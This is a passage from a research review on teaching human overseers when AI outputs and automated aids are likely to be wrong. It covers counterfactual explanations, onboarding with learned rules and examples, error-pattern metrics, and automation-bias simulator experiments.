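A path that crosses a wall makes checking easy because it proves that a particular answer is wrong. An inconsistent pair, such as two conflicting answers about an effusion, only shows a radiologist where to focus, and checking still takes her as much effort.

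A lesson with a good cue could help in that way too. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 20 were wrong, and 14 of those errors were among the 20 outputs with the cue. If each check takes three minutes, an overseer who checks the 20 outputs with the cue finds 14 errors in an hour. If she checks 20 outputs at random instead, she finds an average of four in the same time.

Pairs without a cue could still change the overseer's behaviour by changing how often she expects an error. Suppose a check takes three minutes, she thinks 20% of outputs are wrong, and she considers catching an error worth ten minutes of her time. A check is then worth two minutes on average, so she will not do it. If the lesson raises her estimate to 40%, a check is worth four minutes, and she will check every output.

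General suspicion can therefore help or hurt, depending on how hard outputs are to check. If an overseer can check an output quickly, suspicion leads her to look, and she keeps the right outputs and corrects the wrong ones. If checking is slow or impossible, she may reject outputs without looking, which is blanket distrust. The cost-of-checking account predicts this, but none of these experiments tested it with inconsistent pairs. An experimenter could use the same mazes, first showing people a maze and its mirror image where the system's chosen exits did not match, then varying how hard its answers were to check.

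### Confidence without skill

One objection to counterfactual explanations is that they make people feel they understand a model when they do not. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) reports some evidence of this from an experiment with 60 people and a simulated self-driving car. Participants studied ten crashes. Half the participants saw explanations that identified an earlier action the car could have changed and gave an alternative that would have prevented the crash. The others learned only which action to change.

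Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations. Those who had seen the alternatives identified the right action 42.6% of the time, and the others 42.2%. They found a way to prevent the crash 17.0% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the others. Yet they reported more confidence in their understanding of the car. The evidence for this difference is not very strong (p = 0.034), because confidence was one of eight ratings the researchers compared. There was also no group that never saw explanations, so both kinds might have helped or neither might have.

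Gajcin and Dusparic note that Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, also found that counterfactuals could give people false confidence. Participants in that study first studied a system's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions in new cases. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an app that gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive explanations thought they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than people who saw no explanations. They also tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

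Warren and colleagues' results partly support the objection. People given counterfactual explanations averaged 26.2 on a trust scale, compared with 20.2 for those given causal explanations, although they were not significantly better at predicting the app's answers. But they predicted slightly but significantly better than people who got only the app's answers, and that group's trust score of 23.1 was not significantly lower than theirs.

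People can also be right to rely more on a model without understanding it any better. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group got ordinary counterfactual explanations, which gave a single set of changes to the house that would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000. Another got interval counterfactuals, which gave a range for each change, such as a living area between 85 and 95 square metres. Other groups got feature importance scores or no explanation.

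People given interval counterfactuals guessed the true price more accurately than people given no explanation when both groups could see the model's estimate. When participants later had to predict the model's estimates without help, no group did significantly better than the others. In the last part, participants could make each estimate themselves or leave it to the model, and the interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations. Ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect on any of these measures, but they did not differ significantly from interval counterfactuals either, so the experiment does not establish that ranges work better.

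People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so leaving more estimates to the model probably helped. But Röber and colleagues did not report whether people chose the model more often for the houses it priced well than for those it priced badly. They also note that they would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was justified.

An inconsistent pair is less likely than a counterfactual explanation to make a model look good, since it shows a mistake. But it could make learners overrate their own knowledge. An overseer who has seen five flips and heard a reason for each may feel sure she would spot the next one. Asking her whether the lesson was helpful would not be enough to tell whether she is right, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were better at predicting the model. An experimenter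 could instead ask her how sure she is each time she accepts or rejects an output, and compare her confidence when she is right with her confidence when she is wrong.

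## Experiments that teach people where a model fails

Counterfactual explanations tell people how a model reaches its answers. In several other experiments, people learn, before they start work, when the model's answers are likely to be wrong. A lesson made of inconsistent pairs has the same aim, but these experiments use single examples or written rules. They show how much people can learn about a model's failures in a short course, but not whether pairs are a good way to teach people about those failures.

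### Judging new cases by remembered ones

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from a theory of how people decide whether to rely on an AI system. In this theory, a person remembers examples from her training, and each example covers a region of similar cases. If a new case falls in one region, she does what was right for that example. If it falls in several, she combines what was right for each, giving more weight to the examples most like the new case. If it falls in none, she follows the habits she had before training.

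Suppose a radiologist has learned from one example to distrust the software on blurred scans and from another to trust it on large bleeds. Both lessons apply to a blurred scan with a large bleed, so she follows the example it resembles more. Her training has no effect on how she handles a sharp scan with a small bleed, because neither lesson applies.

This theory allows a computer to choose the examples. The program simulates a learner and tests the simulated learner on cases with known answers. It tries each possible example with each possible region size, keeps the combination that removes the most errors, and then looks for the next combination that removes the most. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice. In the strictest version, the same action must be right for every case in a region.

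A greedy search can miss the best set of examples, but Mozannar and colleagues prove that the strict version achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set's reduction in errors. If an untaught learner makes 40 errors and the best set would cut them to 20, the greedy set cuts them to about 27 or fewer. The proof holds for the simulated learner, who gets the size of every region right, which a real learner may not do.

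Teaching each example takes four steps:

1. The learner answers a question herself or leaves it to the AI.
2. She sees the right answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on the AI.
3. She sees two more cases from the edge of the region, one just inside and one just outside, along with words typical of the region.
4. She writes a rule about when to rely on the AI.

The two cases in the third step are the closest thing here to an inconsistent pair, since they are fairly similar and she should rely on the AI for only one of them. But the AI does not contradict itself, because the cases are different questions with different right answers.

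The researchers tested the method on 150 people, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer, and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first examined a real model but found that its errors fell into only a few small regions, so overseers of real models may have few such regions to learn.

One group of 50 people studied nine examples using the four steps and then answered 15 new questions. They could press a button to let the AI answer but could not see its answer first, so they had to decide based only on their training. The rules they had written stayed on the screen. Another group got no training but could see the AI's answers. A third group studied examples chosen by LIME, without the cases from the edge of each region.

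The trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 and the untrained group 57.6, on a measure that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. Only 25 of the 50 trained people wrote the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. The 25 with the right rules scored 62.8 and the other 25 scored 53.5. But people who write good rules may also be better at answering questions, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

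The published averages also allow a rough estimate of d′, a measure of how well people could tell when the AI would be right. The trained group let the AI answer about 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.23. For people with the right rules, d′ was still only about 0.37. This is surprisingly low, because topic perfectly predicted the AI's errors and people could read the rules. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own rules. An overseer could likewise know exactly where a model fails and still accept its answer when she is stuck.

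### Rules written by software

If half the learners cannot work out the rule, a trainer can give it to them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, software that finds the regions and describes them in words.

The software starts with records of how people do the task alone and how often they rely on the AI without training. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. Then it searches for a region where a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct the most of people's current mistakes. If people already ignore the AI on night-time photographs, an instruction to do so would correct nothing, however often the AI fails there. The software saves the best region and searches for the next.

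To describe a region, a language model reads 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The software then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model writes a new description that takes them into account. One region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description covered the highway, the darkness and the weather, but left out the lack of cars. The search then found a busy city street at night, and two rounds later the description was of "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". In another test, the software described a set of photographs containing apples as "fruit" when it had no outside cases and as "apple" when it did.

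In each lesson, a person judges one example and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, GPT-3.5 helped them answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

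| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After lessons with rules | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons with rules, which also appear during the task | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| No lessons, but rules appear during the task | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| After lessons with examples and feedback only | 80.4 | Not tested |

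On traffic lights, the lessons with rules raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with no lessons, a significant difference (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People chose the AI's answer more often after the lessons (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%), so the lessons did not make them distrust it in general. The extra reliance alone does not explain the gain, because people and the AI were about equally accurate, and using the AI's answer on more photographs at random would have left accuracy near 79%. People most likely became better at choosing when to use the AI, but they may also have become better at spotting traffic lights. The paper does not report separately how often they accepted the AI's right and wrong answers.

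On MMLU, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and because its explanations often included statements that it could not answer, which already warned people. A card showing the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case may also have contributed. Everyone read it, including the people who got no lessons, so the comparison group already knew some of what the lessons taught.

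### Patterns worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) examines other possible explanations for the MMLU result: the model may have had no failure patterns to teach, the software may have described them badly, or team accuracy may have been the wrong thing to measure.

To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two numbers:

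coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

The table applies them to the invented model from earlier, which gets 80 of 100 outputs right. The first two rows are the strong and weak cues from that example, and the third is a new, rarer cue.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
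|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 14 | 6 | 70% | 2.33 |
| Weak cue | 8 | 12 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Rare cue | 3 | 1 | 15% | 3.00 |
| Every output | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0.25 |

The rare cue has the highest error ratio, but an overseer who knew only that cue would get no warning of 17 of the 20 errors. The pattern "every output" covers all the errors but doesn't help her distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. A useful pattern needs both a fairly high error ratio and fairly good coverage of the errors. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model must be wrong on at least a third of the cases that fit a pattern. They add that a hospital might want warnings at a lower ratio.

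By this standard, GPT-3.5 had five error patterns on a set of school mathematics problems, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are now old, and there may be other patterns, because the researchers tested only those that matched the categories of a school curriculum. But if better models tend to have fewer and smaller patterns, teaching people these patterns will become less useful as models improve.

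The error ratio also has the weakness of not comparing a group with the rest of the model's work. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU passed the 0.5 threshold for GPT-3.5, and together they covered every mathematical error. An overseer who learned all five would know to be wary of GPT-3.5 on mathematics. If she worked only on mathematics, this would make her more suspicious without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

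A trainer who knows the right answers could use the same two numbers to choose which inconsistent pairs to teach.

### Descriptions that miss the pattern

The researchers next tested whether software could find the patterns they already knew about. They tried four methods, and a language model scored how well each resulting description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important.

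IntegrAI's average score was 3.25 or lower on every set of patterns. A much simpler method showed GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It scored as high as 4.47 on one set but below 3 on another.

A poor description can lead an overseer to check the wrong problems. One known pattern was failure at multiplying and dividing fractions. In a description that scored 2, this was described as trouble with fractions, "especially addition and subtraction". An overseer who learned that description would check the additions and accept the divisions unchecked. The scores also don't count false patterns, so a method could find every real pattern, add ten false ones and still score 5.

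Weak descriptions may therefore be part of why the MMLU lessons failed. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the lessons with better descriptions.

### Eighteen people out of 20

Stringham and colleagues also argue that team accuracy can hide what people have learned. Someone may rightly distrust GPT-3.5 on an abstract algebra question and then answer it incorrectly herself. So they measured whether people could predict when the model was likely to fail.

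Their 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each read 20 MMLU questions and said for each one whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, with practice and feedback, and answered the same 20 questions again in a new order.

Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average gain was large compared with the spread of scores (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). But people got worse on some subjects, as this selection shows:

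| Subject | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions name nearly all the subjects where results improved, but none of the four where they got worse. For those four, people seem to have applied the closest rule they had. One description said that the AI does well on questions about sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think people applied it to moral scenarios, where the AI does badly. People expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson, and on only three afterwards. They made the opposite mistake with statistics, where the AI does well, apparently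 rejecting its help because of a rule that it is bad at mathematics.

The overall gain is also less impressive than it looks. The caption to one screenshot says people were scored on whether they chose the correct option "based on the onboarding". The score therefore seems to measure how well people applied the lesson, not whether GPT-3.5 got each question right, so an overseer who learned a false rule could still score well.

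The questions that fit no description are a particular problem because the right response to them was "uncertain", which nobody gave before the lesson, when people had no descriptions to compare them with. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, as the paper's account suggests, they alone would raise the average score by about 0.16. The whole gain averaged 0.11 for people with graduate-level training in computer science and 0.20 for the rest. Most of it could therefore come from people learning when to answer "uncertain", which is useful but isn't the same as knowing where the model fails.

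The study also had no control group. People who see the same questions twice may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think. A fair test would give half the participants an unrelated lesson and use new questions in the second round.

### Warnings during the work

A trainer who fears that people will misapply a rule can have software apply it for them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. The researchers told people that the AI was 90% accurate. One group also saw a warning on ten of the 30 cases, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type of case.

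The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI alone. They helped on just one type of case, in which the AI often confused red-bellied woodpeckers with red-headed ones. People who saw only the AI's answers tended to follow them, while those who also saw the warning judged for themselves and did about as well as people with no AI.

The result for hotel reviews is odder. People warned about reviews with more than three exclamation marks did no better on them than people who saw no warning, even though the warning stated that the AI was right on only 20% of these reviews. Since a review is either genuine or fake, they could have got 80% of them right by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. People who cannot tell a genuine review from a fake one may not know how to use such a warning, whereas a radiologist can respond to one by looking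 harder at the scan.

The warnings did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate change.

Cabrera and colleagues also reply to the objection that engineers should fix a known fault instead of teaching people about it. They cite interviews in which engineers described fixing one fault and then seeing the model start to fail somewhere else. New training data can also be slow and expensive to collect, and a warning lets people work with the model as it is in the meantime.

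### Lessons in general doubt

Some lessons teach people that an AI makes mistakes but not where it makes them. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most of them practiced finding the AI's faults. They corrected its explanations of eight reviews, said whether its advice was right, and got feedback. The AI was wrong on four of the eight, which the researchers had picked at random, so there was probably no cue that people could learn to use to predict its mistakes.

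After the exercise, people did slightly worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 36% | 39% |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |

This would be worse than blanket distrust, because people rejected more good advice without rejecting more bad advice. But only two reviews in each round came with wrong advice, so the second row is very uncertain. The control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback, and the change in its results was not significantly different. Tiredness may explain the results, since the session lasted 51 minutes on average.

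Even before the exercise, people thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. Showing them four errors in eight cases was unlikely to correct that underestimate. A trainer who shows striking failures to people who already doubt a model runs the same risk. In the skin-lesion experiment, however, seeing a weakness did not lower people's trust.

Other studies have taught people about AI in general, including Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high school seniors solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of them first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Overall, the students adopted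 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not reduce this over-reliance, and students who had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes still had to work out whether each suggestion was wrong.

### Rules compared with examples

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) compared rules and examples as ways to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews. Some people read rules taken from scientific papers, such as that fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, like a husband or a business trip. Others studied ten reviews in which the AI had highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. Participants then took a test without help from the AI. Each of the six groups had 80 people, and one group received no tutorial.

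People were right about 60% of the time after every kind of tutorial. Those given rules did significantly better than those given no tutorial, and so did those given ten examples picked at random. No tutorial was significantly better than another. Of the people who got both rules and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, a higher share than in any other group, but they were no more accurate.

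These tutorials taught people about fake reviews, not about the model's errors. The model was right on all ten examples, so people couldn't learn from them when to doubt it. In earlier interviews with 16 graduate students, all eight who read rules remembered some and applied them. Of the 12 who studied examples, seven mostly memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the software had highlighted certain words. A learner who doesn't know why a word matters can only memorise it. For example, "Chicago" counts as a sign of a fake review, probably because people who never stayed at the hotel name the city where a real guest would name a particular place.

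In the traffic-light study, people who got rules along with examples and feedback were right 82.6% of the time, and those who got only examples and feedback were right 80.4% of the time. That gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. The regions for the second group also came from a different program, so the rules may not be the reason for the gap.

There is a good case for giving people the rule, though neither experiment proves that rules work better than examples. Half the trained learners in the 2021 study never worked out the rule, even though the AI's errors followed simple topics and each example came with others like it. Real errors follow less tidy patterns, and a few inconsistent pairs would give an overseer less evidence for working out the rule.

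Rules have the opposite fault, because people cannot always tell where a rule stops applying. IntegrAI deals with this by giving the language model cases that almost fit the description but fall outside it. A trainer could do the same for people. After teaching them that GPT-3.5 is good at sociology, she could show them a moral scenario and explain that the rule does not cover it.

Inconsistent pairs could serve a similar purpose. If a model changes its answer when a question contains a double negative, the trainer could state that rule, show two pairs where it happens, and then show a third pair in which a different rewording leaves the answer unchanged. To test whether the pairs add anything, an experimenter would need four groups: one with the rule, one with the pairs, one with both and one with neither.

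## Experiments that train operators on failing automation

An overseer who knows that a model can fail still has to look for failures while working. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, were testing whether people do this long before the first chatbots. In their experiments, people run a simulated aircraft or spacecraft with an automated aid that occasionally fails. In some experiments the aid also fails during training, so trainees find out what happens when they trust it at the wrong moment. The aids were simpler than today's AI models, and participants were not shown inconsistent pairs, but the researchers did record what people did after training, in one experiment a week later.

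### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can mislead its user in two ways. She makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong recommendation, for example when a radiologist confirms a false flag. An error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not report, such as a bleed that the software failed to flag.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce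 six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. People with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

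Over all 100 events, people with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average and people without it to 83.7, so taking the aid away would have caused more errors than it prevented. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

People carried out about 94% of the right instructions and 65% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.2 and a criterion c of about −1.0. The gauges on the same screen were perfectly reliable, so d′ could have been far higher.

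These people underrated the aid and still followed it when it was wrong. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right, when both figures were 94%. This casts doubt on any lesson that works only by lowering people's opinion of a model, since underrating the aid did not make these people check it. People who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions did follow fewer of the wrong ones (r = −0.44), but they gave their estimates after the task, and catching the aid's errors may have lowered their opinion of it. People who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (r = 0.66).

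### Orders, reminders and accountability

Skitka also tested whether instructions could reduce these errors, using the same flight task with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must check every one. They told a third group the same thing as the second, and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions.

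The first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Teaching people about the errors therefore cut errors of commission by about a third. The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the word "Verify" or a second crew member. Skitka does not report what share of the right instructions each group followed, so we can't tell whether the third group became better at spotting wrong instructions or just less willing to follow any.

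Nothing in the experiment reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that an instruction on the screen reminds people of what they have learned, so when the aid displays nothing, they have no prompt to look.

Making people answer for their work has had mixed results. In a 1998 simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias*, holding professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the feeling may not be the cause. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their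 decisions.

### Alarms that failed in training

People can be prepared for errors by being told about them or by experiencing a few. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two methods in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure.

The students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid normally sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, each visible for ten seconds. They also had to write down a reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

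On the first day, the trainees spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid for an hour and faced ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of the trainees and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. Those in the second group recorded the faults they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they knew that the aid had missed something.

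Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

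The gap at the first missed fault is very large, but the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, because the people who had only been warned had now seen the aid miss one too. They seem to have learned as much from one failure at work as the others had from two in practice. The training moved that first failure into practice, where nobody could get hurt, which is a good reason for a hospital to do the same.

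### Failures of another kind

The benefit did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Before ordering a repair, both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then everyone had also dealt with two faults that the aid missed in the main session, so recent experience with missed faults did not keep most participants from following a wrong diagnosis.

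Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses in practice but did not miss any faults. The result was the mirror image:

| Failure met in practice | Checking while the aid reports no fault | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More than in the warned group | No difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No difference | More thorough than in the warned group |

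The lack of difference in the bottom row comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the other results. But together the two experiments suggest that people learn which of an aid's functions has failed and watch that one, rather than judging the aid as a whole.

Seeing one fault did not make trainees suspicious of everything the aid did, which should reassure anyone who fears blanket distrust. But it also means that a course has to include every kind of failure that matters. Bahner and colleagues draw that conclusion for operators, and it would apply to radiologists too. A radiologist who has seen only false alarms in training may check every flag carefully and still miss the bleeds that the software does not flag.

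A later experiment with 45 people and a longer delay supports the same conclusion. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. For one group the system always worked, for another it detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and for a third it failed to detect them. A week later, all three groups worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did. The groups trusted the system to different degrees at the start of the test, but those differences disappeared during the session.

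### What one early failure changes

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, to see how long the effect of one failure lasts. After two sessions of practice and a test, 88 engineering students supervised a newer version of the spacecraft system. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final wrong one for everyone.

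Nine of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The difference is statistically significant but is based on only 11 errors. Everyone had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, so the early failure must have had an effect beyond that of the warning.

In the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen the early failure trusted the aid much less at first, and needed about 20 good diagnoses to regain their original level of trust. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Before accepting a correct diagnosis, they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for people who had not seen a failure. A trust questionnaire at the end of those 20 diagnoses would have missed this lasting effect on behaviour. Manzey,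 Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise report that an aid's failures affect behaviour more than its successes do.

People who had seen the early failure did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis, but both groups already checked nearly everything, so there was little extra work to measure. In the 2008 experiment, trainees who had seen the aid miss faults made about a third more checks while it reported no problem. The spacecraft task may have left enough time for those checks, but a radiologist who did a third more checking on every normal scan would have to take that time from other work.

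Neither paper reports how many correct diagnoses people rejected, so nobody can calculate d′ from them. The extra checks probably led to few such rejections, because the readings showed clearly whether the aid was right.

### Why a warning is not enough

Every participant in these simulator experiments had heard that the aid could fail, yet many did not check it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain this in terms of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

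In the spacecraft task, a person who forgets to record the minute's reading has failed at an assigned task, but skipping a check of the aid usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right, and leaves more time for everything else. The warning convinced her that the aid sometimes fails but didn't give her any more attention, so she can still find something else more pressing at each moment.

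Reichenbach and colleagues describe how skipping checks could become a habit. Each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes the next check seem less necessary, and when skipping it has no bad result, people skip more. A failure lowers trust and leads people to check more, and one failure outweighs many successes. The study's data support only part of this account. Among people who had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first 15 correct diagnoses, but checking did not fall significantly, and they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Two hours of work may be too short for carelessness to develop, at least among people who knew researchers were watching them.

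Operators can also fail to pay attention while they check. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers asked them what the readings had shown, four could not answer correctly. Three of those four recalled a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth person had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain why. A hospital that counts how often radiologists open the scan before accepting a flag would record people like these four as careful checkers.

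Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". After Skitka's lesson about the two kinds of error, people still followed more than two in six wrong instructions, and 18% of the trainees who had seen the automation miss faults still overlooked the next fault it missed. But both kinds of training reduced errors, and a large reduction is worth having in a hospital.

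### The same bias with AI systems

Recent studies find automation bias with AI aids too, including among clinicians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort fits the attention account, because people have less reason to look for errors that are a nuisance to fix. The report also notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, much as a wrong first diagnosis did on the simulated spacecraft.

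This research does not replace the older training experiments, because the labelling study varied effort, not whether people had seen the AI fail in practice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that earlier reviews dealt with traditional computer aids and that research on AI-driven workplaces is still limited. Modern AI also differs from the spacecraft aid, which had a few separate functions, so people could easily tell an alarm from a diagnosis. A chatbot does everything in the same fluent prose, so an overseer may find it harder to work out which of its abilities has failed.

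Exposure to a faulty AI system can make people's own judgments worse. Vicente et al. (2025) had people classify simulated tissue samples for an invented disease, with advice from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of sample. When they later worked without the AI, they still made more errors on that type than people who had never had its advice. Although they had encountered many failures, they seem to have learned the AI's mistake instead of learning to watch for it. Trainers therefore cannot assume that practising with an unreliable model will make people careful, because people also have to find out that the model was wrong.

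### Living through a failure and reading about one

Operators of the simulated spacecraft found out when they had accepted a wrong diagnosis, because the repair did not work, the alarm stayed on, and they had to control the faulty part by hand until they found the real cause. An overseer who reads a pair of inconsistent answers faces no similar consequence, and without an expert's label she does not learn which answer was wrong.

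The experiments cannot show whether the surprise of a failure, the extra work it caused or the knowledge that the aid had been wrong made the difference. Participants either got a general warning or experienced a failure. No group read a description of a particular failure, which would have been closest to a lesson with pairs. A pair is more specific than "this aid may fail", so it may have more effect than the warnings did, but perhaps less than experiencing a failure, because a reader has nothing at stake.

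The spacecraft failures had no obvious cue, so trainees could not learn in advance which diagnosis would be wrong. General suspicion still helped them because they could confirm or reject a diagnosis with a few clicks, which fits the account that suspicion helps more when checking is easy. Uncued pairs would help less with a faint effusion, because a radiologist can look hard at the X-ray and still be unsure.

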